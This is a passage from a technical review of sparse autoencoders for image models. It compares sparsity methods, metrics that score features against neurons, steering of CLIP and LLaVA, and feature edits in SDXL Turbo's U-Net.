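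TopK assigns the same number of features to every activation, whether it comes from a blank wall or a face. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the B × k highest scores across a batch of B activations. On GPT-2 Small, another language model, some activations had one active feature and others had more than 80. During training, an activation's code depends on the rest of the batch. After training, they remove this dependence by using a fixed threshold, which is the lowest score kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

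JumpReLU instead learns a separate threshold θ_i for each feature. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. Plain ReLU only sets negative scores to zero, so if a feature tends to score slightly above zero when its concept is absent, ReLU keeps these false positives. Lowering the offset removes them, but it also lowers every score the feature gives when the concept is present.

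Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features (the L0 penalty) in place of their total strength. A count moves in jumps, so a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on any one activation unchanged, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \text{score}=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

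Here p_i(θ_i) is the density of the feature's scores at its threshold, and I_i measures how much the reconstruction error grows when a borderline score is set to zero. Training estimates these quantities from scores in a narrow band around the threshold. It raises the threshold if keeping borderline scores reduces the error by less than λ, and lowers it if keeping them reduces the error by more.

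On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than both on two smaller models, though on one of them, replacing the activations with JumpReLU's reconstructions mostly did less harm to the model's predictions. None of this evidence comes from image models. The methods differ mainly in reconstruction. In interpretability studies by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, randomly chosen JumpReLU and TopK features were about equally easy to interpret. The choice of sparsity rule therefore probably has more effect on how much of the activations the dictionary captures than on how easy its features are to interpret.

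### Features that never switch on

A feature that never reaches the top k adds nothing to any reconstruction, so its weights receive no gradient and it tends to stay off. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features became inactive this way when they did nothing to prevent it.

They used two. They started each encoder row pointing the same way as its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss, which they call AuxK. Let e = a − â be the error left by the main reconstruction, and let ê be an attempt to rebuild that error from dead features only, typically the 512 with the highest scores. The full loss is

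$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat e\|^2,$$

with α usually 1/32. Dead features now receive a gradient towards whatever the live ones miss, and some of them come back into use. This added about 10 percent to the cost of training, and in the SAE with 16 million features only 7 percent were dead at the end. Tinaz and colleagues used the same loss with 256 dead features, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, which predict a sublayer's output from its input.

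### Applying an SAE to a grid of positions

Researchers usually treat each position in a layer's grid as a separate training example and train one SAE on all of them, so each image provides many examples. Tinaz and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, which yield 51 million activations from a 16 × 16 grid at a single denoising step. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

All positions share a dictionary, so each feature has a value at every position. These values form a map of the image, as a convolutional unit's activations do, and researchers can compare this map with the outlines of objects, as in network dissection. However, the SAE processes each position separately, so a feature can reflect an object's shape or surroundings only if earlier layers have put that information into the activation at that position.

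The alternative is to pool each layer's grid into one vector per image before training. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) did this with photographs passed through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. The resulting features describe whole images, which suits questions such as which layer distinguishes breeds of dog. But they don't show where in an image they are active, and they probably represent small objects less well, because pooling mixes the few positions those objects occupy with all the others.

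Sparse autoencoders for U-Nets are commonly trained on a block's update, which is what the block adds to its input, rather than on its output. The update is better evidence of what the block does, but it leaves out what earlier blocks contributed, so it is worse evidence of what the model represents at that point. Adding a direction to the update also adds it to the output, so for steering, the choice between the two affects only which directions are available.

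Normalisation looks like a technical detail, but it influences what the dictionary contains. If one coordinate varies ten times as much as another, the same relative mistake contributes a hundred times as much to the squared error. Diffusion transformers, with their few oversized channels, are an extreme case. Gao and colleagues centre each activation and scale it to length one, so all activations count about equally. Yeung and colleagues instead give every coordinate the same average and spread, separately at each denoising step. They also show that training on linearly transformed activations is the same as training on the originals with a different measure of error. For an invertible matrix L,

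$$\|L(a-\hat a)\|^2 = (a-\hat a)^{T} L^{T}L\,(a-\hat a).$$

The scaling therefore helps determine which content gets a feature. It also changes what explained variance means, so its values are not directly comparable between papers that normalise differently.

### How many features, and how many at once

Reconstruction improves with the width of the dictionary, n, and the number of active features, k. Surkov and colleagues found that explained variance rose with both in SDXL Turbo. Tinaz and colleagues kept the width at 5,120 and doubled k from 10 to 20. Halfway through generation, explained variance in the three blocks they studied rose from 38 to 45 percent, from 51 to 57 percent and from 45 to 53 percent. Twenty active features therefore capture roughly half of the variation in 1,280 numbers.

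Adding features makes the result less simple, because each extra active feature lengthens the description of a position and each extra dictionary entry is one more thing to label. Widening the dictionary can also bring only a small improvement. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error on GPT-4's activations as a function of the dictionary's width, n, and the number of active features, k. Under this formula, with 32 active features, doubling the width reduces the reducible part of the error by about 11 percent, and about a fifth of the variance remains unexplained at any width. Image models may behave differently.

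Better reconstruction doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything by having an entry for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches d, for the same reason that two features were enough for two units in the worked example. Between these extremes, the best setting depends on the test. On GPT-2 Small, simple text patterns described features best when the dictionary was wide and k was low. But when the test was how well the best single feature predicted each of 61 known categories, results improved as k grew and then got worse.

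On that second test, SAE features did much better than single channels of the residual stream. This compares features with units directly, but single channels are a weak baseline because the axes of a residual stream have no special significance.

### Inspecting a feature

To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher runs many images through the model, records the feature's value at each position, and collects the images where it is highest. Overlaying these values on each image shows which part of the picture the feature responded to.

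To check whether such collections were consistent, Kim and colleagues took the top ten images for each of the 1,000 most active features and measured the spread of the images' class labels, which the SAE had not used in training. On pet photographs, the spread was lowest in the second stage of the U-Net's up path. They also gave sets of top images to GPT-4o, a multimodal model, which classified 47 percent of the features in this stage as fine-grained, compared with 25 percent in the bottleneck. They warn that its answers were noisy and sensitive to the prompt's wording.

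Tinaz and colleagues used the maps to label features automatically. A segmentation pipeline outlined the objects in 40,000 generated images, and a feature received an object's name if its map overlapped the outline with an IoU above 0.5. This cutoff isn't comparable to the 0.04 used in network dissection, because the maps were thresholded differently. Network dissection keeps only the top 0.5 percent of positions, while Tinaz and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.1.

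Most of the maps they looked at covered regions with one meaning, such as a pavement, a plate or a hat. Several features often covered the same region, perhaps because one stood for "food" and another for "round". Some features were active almost everywhere, which may reflect style or setting. Others were active only at certain corners or edges, regardless of the image. The researchers suspect that this last group is an artefact of a fixed k. If an activation contains fewer than k meaningful concepts, the SAE can still reduce its error by using extra features to reach k. If they are right, BatchTopK should produce fewer such features, since it doesn't require the same number of active features at every position.

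Top-activating images can mislead here, as they did with the GAN's "sofa" unit, because they show only the top of a feature's activation range. A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a language-model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on an automated test because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered many in which the feature was inactive. To catch this kind of error in an image feature, researchers need images that fit the description but don't activate the feature, and a gallery of top-activating images contains none.

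An accurate description of a feature, like that of a single unit, is only correlational evidence. A feature that is active on every beach may help generate the beach or be a by-product that has no effect on later layers. Tinaz and colleagues therefore use steering to test for causal effects.

### Older ways of finding concepts

Researchers were already splitting image activations into concepts before SAEs became popular. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods solve versions of one problem. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A and look for two smaller matrices such that

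$$A \approx UV^{T}.$$

V contains the concept directions, and U records how much of each concept is in each activation. In k-means clustering, each activation belongs to exactly one concept. This resembles TopK with k = 1, except that the concept cannot vary in strength. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in U and V to be zero or more. An SAE computes U with a neural network and limits how many of its entries can be non-zero.

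Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods, but not an SAE, on the penultimate layer of three classifiers. These are the results for ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The last column measures how much the concepts changed when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the images.

| Method | Relative error | Share of coefficients at zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
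| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

PCA rebuilds activations best but uses every direction for every image. It also cannot have more directions than the layer has units, so it cannot represent superposition. It can overlook a concept present in all the images, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs, because it adds no variance. NMF is a compromise, and Fel and colleagues considered its concepts particularly easy to interpret, but it needs non-negative activations. A convolutional layer that ends in ReLU produces these, but a transformer block's update generally contains negative numbers. These methods also extracted a small set of concepts for one class at a time, whereas an SAE learns one large dictionary for all images.

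*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that NMF and k-means may find better concepts than PCA because they choose each concept's weight by a non-linear procedure, so the weight can depend on which other concepts fit. PCA computes the weights linearly. All three methods, like an SAE, then rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of concepts. Sparsity also helped in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), which compared methods on pixels instead of activations. A sparse dictionary with about ten active entries per patch learned localised features from natural images, while PCA and NMF did not.

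The older methods are still used as baselines, for example in *SCoCCA* (2026). That paper also describes SpLiCE, which uses a fixed dictionary instead of learning one. The dictionary's directions are CLIP's text embeddings of 15,000 frequent words and phrases and of the dataset's class names. SpLiCE uses an L1 penalty to select a few of these directions for each image. Every direction therefore has a name from the start, but SpLiCE, like network dissection, cannot find a concept that is missing from its list.

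## Features and neurons compared in vision encoders

Single units are hardest to improve on in layers where they are already easy to interpret, such as the early layers of the classifier InceptionV1. These layers contain curve detectors, a well-studied family of neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on these layers. Some of the resulting features were curve detectors that filled gaps in the family, and others were interpretable features that are not apparent from the individual neurons.

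This setting favours single units, because concepts in convolutional layers tend to align with them, as in the rotation experiment on AlexNet. If no unit is tuned to an orientation, the layer can still represent it as a mixture of units, but examining one unit at a time will miss it. Gorton's result is therefore mainly a gain in coverage, since the known curve detectors were already interpretable. Researchers could also tell which detectors were missing, because a family of curve detectors should include every orientation. Most layers contain no such family, so comparing their neurons with features requires a more general measure.

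### A score for monosemanticity

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a measure of whether a neuron responds to a single concept and applied it to CLIP. If it does, the images that activate it should resemble each other, and one can check this without naming the concept.

To score neuron k, they run N images through CLIP and rescale the neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Let a_n be the rescaled activation for image n. A second image encoder acts as the judge. It turns each image into a vector, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the neuron:

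$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

The published equation divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A feature active on only a few images would then score close to zero, even if those images were very similar. The published scores near 1 therefore presumably come from the weighted average that the paper describes in words. The same calculation works for an SAE feature.

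Pach and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet photographs, using CLIP's class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. They compared BatchTopK with a variant called a Matryoshka SAE, which has to rebuild the activation from a small first group of features, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This should put broad concepts in the first group, and on photographs of plants and animals the later groups did tend to contain narrower categories. Both kinds of SAE kept about 20 features active per image.

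These scores are for Matryoshka SAEs on the encoder's 768-dimensional final output. The scoring used either DINOv2 or a smaller CLIP model.

| Score | Neurons | As many features as neurons | 4 times as many | 64 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, judged by DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Best, judged by DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Mean, judged by CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
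| Best, judged by CLIP | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A dictionary with only as many features as the layer has neurons already did much better than the neurons, so the improvement does not depend on having more units. About 90 percent of that dictionary's features outscored the neurons. Making the dictionary four times as wide helped further. In still wider dictionaries, the number of features that scored well kept growing, but their share fell.

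Sparsity also raised the scores, but it reduced the variance that the SAE explained. The mean score was highest, at 0.37, with one active feature per image, but the SAE then explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations. With 50 active features, explained variance rose to 75 percent and the mean score fell to 0.07.

The mean scores are also far below the best scores. A feature that scores 0.9 has top images of a single subject, such as close-ups of koalas, and most features are much less uniform. Even the perfect scores may be less impressive than they look, because a feature active on just two near-identical photographs would score 1. Very wide dictionaries are the most likely to contain such features.

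### What the score measures

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. For each of 1,000 questions, three people saw two grids, each showing the 16 images that most activated a different neuron or feature, and chose the grid that looked more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring grid 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90 percent when the gap was widest.

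The scores depend heavily on which model measures similarity. Going from neurons to the dictionary four times as wide multiplies the mean score by 17 with DINOv2, but only raises it from 0.48 to 0.62 with the smaller CLIP model. The ranking is the same with both models, and people agreed with each about equally often. So it seems reasonable to use the score to say which of two features is more uniform, but not by how much. DINOv2 is probably the safer choice for evaluating CLIP, since a second CLIP model may miss the same things as the first. Either model will underrate a concept whose examples don't look alike. A feature for pairs of things would be active on two cups and on two horses, but an encoder that compares overall content would rate those pictures as dissimilar.

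A bigger problem is that a neuron can score low simply because it is active on unrelated images. An SAE feature is at zero on most images, whereas a CLIP neuron has a nonzero value on all of them. In an invented set of 1,000 images, ten show koalas. Any two koala images have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. A feature that is fully active on the koalas and at zero elsewhere scores 0.9, because only the koala pairs have any weight. A neuron whose rescaled activation is 1 on the koalas and 0.5 on everything else has the same top ten images but scores 0.01, because the koala pairs make up only 45 of a total weight of about 127,000.

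The scores of CLIP's neurons look more like the average similarity between any two ImageNet pictures than a measure of how readable each neuron is. When Pach and colleagues scored the neurons with DINOv2, the mean was 0.0135 at all five places they examined in the network, and the standard deviation was never more than 0.0004. Real differences in readability would be unlikely to produce such uniform scores.

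The low score is defensible because a neuron with a middling value on every image contributes to the representation of every image. A label taken from its top ten images therefore describes little of what it does, as with the GAN's "sofa" unit. But this argument is about density, and it would apply even to a neuron whose strongest responses were easy to name. The human study tests more directly whether those responses are easy to name, since people saw only the top images, some of which came from raw neurons. However, its published results pool neurons with features, so they don't show how the neurons did on their own.

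Pach and colleagues compared the features with neurons from the residual stream and from the encoder's final output, where individual coordinates have no special significance. The neurons inside CLIP's MLP layers would have been a harder test for the features.

### Whole categories in DINOv2

A control with random directions helps to separate what an SAE learns from what any large set of directions would contain. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, included one in their study of DINOv2. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the lowest entries. For each feature, they collected the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then divided the number of activating classes by the number of classes in that category. (They call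 the result ontological coverage, which has nothing to do with how much of the model a dictionary covers.)

Suppose a category for whales contains two classes, orcas and grey whales. A feature that is active on both classes gets a score of 2/2, or 1. A feature that is active on orcas and canoes gets a score close to zero, because the smallest category that includes both contains far more than two classes.

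Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. One layer near the end of the network had 90 features that each perfectly matched a group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

The random control rules out the possibility that features do better only because there are more of them. It is less clear how badly the original coordinates did, because they have a value on every image and the result depends on the rule for deciding which classes activate them. Like the CLIP neurons, they also come from places where single coordinates have no special role. Only 479 features, about one in a thousand, passed this test. The others may still mean something, since a feature that responded consistently to a colour or a pose would fail it.

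Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the sparse codes of DINOv2's final layer. On ImageNet, these were slightly more accurate than classifiers trained on the original activations (83.8 versus 83.2 percent). On paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, they were less accurate (66.3 versus 75.2 percent). A dictionary learned from photographs seems to keep the information that distinguishes the classes in photographs but lose some that helps distinguish them in art.

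### Matching features to human annotations

WordNet's categories are kinds of things, but people also describe images by attributes, such as a striped belly or a cone-shaped bill. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with existing human labels for images. They used CUB, a bird dataset with 312 attributes, and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of objects. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2.

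Klotz and colleagues count a feature as present in an image if its value is above zero, and measure its agreement with an attribute by the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature). SAEs often split one concept between several features, so they also build small groups of features. Their algorithm picks the feature that best matches the attribute and sets aside the images that feature accounts for. It then picks the feature that best matches the remaining images. It stops after three features or when F1 no longer improves. The group is active whenever any of its features is.

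In an invented example, 100 images show a striped belly. One feature is active on 60 images, 54 of which show the striped belly, giving an F1 of 0.68. A second feature is active on 50 other images, 40 of which show it. Together the two features are active on 110 images, 94 of which show it, and F1 rises to 0.90.

Larger dictionaries find more matches by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. But a feature can match "car" because it responds to roads, and for this they needed pictures that differ in one respect only. They used Flux2, an image-editing model, to give a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one, or to remove the car from a street. After checking the edits they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. A group that represents the attribute should switch on when the edit adds it and off when the edit removes it:

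$$\mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Each Δ is the average change in a group's state, counting active as 1 and inactive as 0. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds, where an edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 for the scenes, where edits only remove objects.

Trained SAEs did clearly better than untrained ones on both tests, and the TAPAScore dropped to almost zero with untrained SAEs or random activations. The monosemanticity score barely changed. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all features, and acknowledge that it was not meant for rating a whole dictionary. Still, an untrained TopK SAE is as sparse as a trained one and has nearly the same average score, so some of the gap between neurons and features that Pach and colleagues measured may come from sparsity rather than learning.

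Groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did. With groups of up to ten features, Matryoshka SAEs for CLIP scored 0.34 on the scenes with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, after subtracting the untrained baseline. On the bird attributes, all four types of SAE for CLIP scored well below linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations using the labels. The activations therefore contain information about these attributes that the dictionaries don't isolate.

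Larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but respond worse to the edits. This was clearest for TopK SAEs with CLIP on bird images, where matching improved up to 2,048 features while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs partly avoided it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, with 16 to 32 active features, which conflicts with widening a dictionary to cover more concepts.

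The edits also changed the state of groups for attributes they were meant to leave alone, on average in 12 percent of cases for scenes and 21 percent for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but one in five is a lot for anyone who wants to rely on a single label. Some of these changes may come from imperfectly edited pictures, because a blind recheck rejected about a tenth of the bird edits that had passed the automatic filter.

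Some concepts were matched poorly or not at all. The four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one contained no visible ball. A group matched to orange upperparts picked out birds with orange underparts, so it had learned the colour but not its position on the bird. No group matched purple underparts, probably because very few birds in the dataset have them.

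Klotz and colleagues did not run these tests on raw neurons, so the results show how good the features are but not whether they are better than neurons. A neuron's activation is almost never zero, so zero is not a natural cutoff, and applying the method to neurons would require choosing a threshold for each one, as network dissection does.

### Where the evidence for a feature lies

In a vision transformer, the patches where a feature is most active may not be the ones that caused it to activate, because self-attention lets the feature depend on other parts of the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used attribution methods to estimate how much each patch contributed to a feature's activation. For CLIP features, the attribution maps often differed from the activation maps. One feature that looked like a detector for open mouths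 also needed eyes and a nose, and Han and colleagues describe it as a "roaring face" feature. When they tested the two kinds of map by inserting patches into images, the patches chosen by attribution restored or suppressed the feature more effectively than the most active patches did.

Features share this problem with any unit in a late transformer layer. The convolutional units in network dissection had it in a weaker form, since each one takes input from only a limited area around its position. A label based on the location of the activation therefore needs a further check.

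Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how much a CLIP feature depends on the rest of the image. They took two crops of one picture, the second shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically, so the crops share almost all their pixels. A feature that responds to fur should be active on the same fur in both crops. If its activation moves to a different part of the picture, something other than the local content must be affecting where the feature is active.

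To measure the jump, they scale each activation map M so that it sums to one and calculate the earth mover's distance (EMD). If the map were a pile of sand, this would be the least work needed to rearrange one pile into the other, meaning the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it travels. They divide by D, the diagonal of the overlapping grid, and average over the five images that activate the feature most:

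$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big).$$

This is called the contextual dependency score. It is 0 for a feature that stays in place and close to 1 for one that moves from one corner to the opposite corner.

In three CLIP models, most features had low scores, but some formed separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a cutoff between the peaks for each model, which put 15 to 32 percent of the features in the high group. These features were most active on outlier tokens, which are a few patches with unusually large activations. Such patches often lie in plain background and hold information about the whole image. In one of the models, the average activation of the high group was 172 on outlier tokens and 3 on ordinary ones. A researcher who labelled such a feature by its location might call it "sky" when the encoder is only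 using that patch of sky to store a summary of the scene. The images that most activated the high-scoring features also had less in common, though this varied.

They then removed each group from the activations and trained simple classifiers on what was left. For the same model, removing the stable, local features cut the score on a segmentation benchmark from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the shifting ones left it at 26.4. In ImageNet classification, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 78.3 percent without the local features and rose to 81.3 percent without the shifting ones. The larger drop in segmentation fits its need for local detail. But the local group had 27,887 features and the other had 4,881, and removing more features would probably do more damage whatever they represented. The pattern also did not hold in the model with the highest input resolution, where removing the local features improved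 classification.

### Steering through the encoder

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced metrics for how precisely one can change CLIP's output by changing a single neuron or feature. By these metrics, 10 to 15 percent of neurons and of features were steerable. The SAEs still provided thousands more steerable features than the model had steerable neurons, because they had so many more features. If the rate were 12 percent for each, a layer of 1,000 neurons would have 120 steerable neurons and an SAE with 30,000 features would have 3,600 steerable features. On this evidence, a randomly chosen feature is about as likely to be steerable as a randomly chosen neuron, but having more steerable features improves the chance that one of them controls the thing you want to change.

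Joseph and colleagues also suppressed selected features to stop CLIP from relying on the wrong cue. This improved results on a dataset of faces, on a dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the background, and on typographic attacks, where a misleading word written in the picture causes a wrong classification. Their defence against typographic attacks was the best published at the time. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

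An edit to an encoder also affects any model that receives its output. Pach and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They inserted an SAE near the end of the encoder, set one feature to a chosen value α at every image token, and passed on the reconstructed tokens, without changing LLaVA's own weights. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote about love and the colour white. As they raised the value of a "pencil" feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils until it was only about them. They also lowered a "knife" feature below zero for a photograph of strawberries and knives on a cutting board. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils, then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

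For a broader test, they asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word, and repeated this with each of 1,000 features set to 100 in turn. They then used CLIP to compare the word with the images that most activate the feature. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. A random class name paired with a random image scored 0.185, and the correct name scored 0.283, so steering raised the score by about half the difference between a random name and a correct one. This is good evidence that many features affect the output in the way their top images suggest. But they did not steer raw neurons in the same way for comparison, and they measured whether the intended concept appeared, not what else changed.

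Editing features can also change generated images. Some image generators take CLIP's vector for an image as input, and *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) used one of them, Kandinsky, to turn edited vectors back into images. The SAE was trained on 1.4 million image vectors. About 58,000 of its 163,000 features were ever active, including features for golden retrievers, image borders, stylistic effects and the presence of two of something, which is the kind of concept that a similarity score would underrate.

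Daujotas reports that editing features changed the content of the pictures while keeping them coherent, and that several edits could be combined to transfer a subject, add one property of a style or remove something. He also devised a way to preview a feature's effect. For many features, one explanation covered both the images that activate them and the effect of adding them. This is stronger evidence than the top activating images alone, which can't rule out that a feature is a by-product. Because CLIP's vector describes the whole image, an edit can't be limited to one area, as it can inside a diffusion model.

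*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less favorable results for ordinary SAEs. Its experiments steered UnCLIP, another generator that works from CLIP's vectors, starting from a white image. Ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisy images, and the paper's modified SAE produced better ones. The comparison consists of selected examples and comes from the people who designed the modification, but it suggests that a feature can be easy to interpret and still work poorly for steering.

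### Concepts as regions

All of this assumes that a concept is a direction that can be turned up or down without changing other concepts. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on DINOv2 and then questioned that assumption. The dictionary worked well for interpreting the model, and showed that different tasks drew on different families of features. Segmentation used features for boundaries, depth estimation used three families of monocular cues, and classification used "Elsewhere" detectors, which are active everywhere except on the object. Other features were specific to certain tokens and captured properties of the whole scene, such as illumination or motion blur.

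The "Elsewhere" detectors would be easy to misread because their activation maps cover the background. A method that labels a feature by the region where it activates would name the grass or the water, although the inactive region is what matters for classification.

The directions had more structure than one would expect from a set of independent concepts. Some pairs formed opposite ends of a single axis. An SAE whose code cannot be negative needs two features for such an axis, and their labels make sense only together. Directions that served the same task clustered in particular subspaces. Some of the structure was also dense. Information about a patch's position took up only two dimensions, and a sparse code is poorly suited to such content. Neighbouring patches stayed close together even after the researchers removed this information.

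Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a different geometry, derived from how attention works. Since the weights in an attention head are never negative and sum to one, its output lies inside the shape whose corners are the value vectors. The outputs of several heads add up, so the possible totals form the Minkowski sum of those shapes, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each. On this view, a concept is a region around a corner rather than a direction that extends without limit. A patch showing a brown rabbit, for example, is close to the "rabbit" corner among animals, the "brown" corner among colours and the "fluffy" corner among textures.

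Because the weights sum to one, making a patch more of a rabbit must make it less of every other animal, while an SAE can raise its rabbit feature without changing its horse feature. A region also has an edge, so if you keep adding the rabbit direction, you eventually reach activations that no image produces. This might be one reason why strong steering damages the output. The argument from attention is sound for a single layer's heads, but MLP layers and the residual stream add vectors of their own, and the paper reports what it calls empirical signals of the geometry, which do not prove it. If this geometry is right, single units have the same problem as SAE features, since a coordinate axis is also a straight line.

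A dictionary also depends on the weights of the model it was trained on. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on CLIP and then applied it to a copy fine-tuned for classification. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than returning a vector of zeros, and only 19 percent of the original features were still in use. Penalising changes to the activations during fine-tuning kept the unexplained fraction at 0.23, although a third of the features still changed. A fine-tuned network has the same neurons as before, so examining them requires no new training, but their old labels would also need checking after a change as large as the one without the penalty.

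## Dictionaries in a diffusion U-Net, and their edits compared with neuron edits

An edit inside a diffusion model's U-Net can change a face or a patch of wall without changing the rest of the picture, because the U-Net computes a separate activation for every position in a grid. Several groups began training SAEs on U-Nets in 2024. Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024), in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the bottleneck, whose activations researchers call h-space. They found that changing one feature at a single denoising step altered the image in a meaningful way. Kim and colleagues studied several stages of Stable Diffusion 1.5, mainly to find out what information each stage holds.

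Surkov and colleagues made the fullest comparison with neurons, in a study first published in October 2024 and finalized a year later. They trained dictionaries for four parts of SDXL Turbo, edited images with the features, and attempted the same edits with neurons. This resembles the GAN experiments that removed trees and added doors, except that features and neurons were tested on the same task. The first and final versions of the study report different outcomes.

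### Four blocks and four dictionaries

Surkov and colleagues chose which of SDXL Turbo's 11 transformer blocks to study by removing each block's update in turn and checking the effect on images from five prompts. Four blocks in the middle of the U-Net mattered most: down.2.1 in the down path, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the up path. Removing down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects, while removing up.0.1 took away most of the colours and textures. Removing either of the other two had subtler effects. Users of the model already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block.

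Each of the four blocks has its own TopK SAE, trained on the block's updates for 1.5 million prompts. One image gives 16 × 16 = 256 activations, so each SAE was trained on 384 million of them. Most of the published examples use a dictionary of 5,120 features, four times the number of coordinates in an activation, with 10 features active at each position. No features were dead at the end of training.

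To find out what the dictionaries miss, the researchers generated 100 images in which a dictionary's reconstruction of one block's update replaced the update itself, and compared them with the originals. They measured the difference with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which is the distance between the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network. LPIPS is zero for identical images and higher for images that look less alike.

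| Block | Explained variance, 10 active | LPIPS, 10 active | Explained variance, 20 active | LPIPS, 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 0.26 | 78.8% | 0.22 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 0.16 | 66.5% | 0.13 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 0.16 | 70.6% | 0.13 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 74.2% | 0.11 |

The dictionary for down.2.1 has the highest explained variance, yet using its reconstructions changes the picture most. The effect on the picture depends on how later blocks process the error, which explained variance doesn't measure. A small error in a block that sets the composition can move an object, while a larger one in mid.0 may hardly show. The researchers describe the changes as minor, but they avoid them when editing by adding feature directions to the original update instead of replacing it with a reconstruction.

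### Turning a feature up, down or on by itself

The basic edit scales a feature that is already active. If u_ij is the block's update at position (i, j), s_ij the feature's value there and f its decoder direction, the new update is

$$u'_{ij} = u_{ij} + \beta\, s_{ij}\, f.$$

The edit does not change positions where the feature is inactive, because s_ij = 0 there. Setting β to 1 doubles the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 cancels it.

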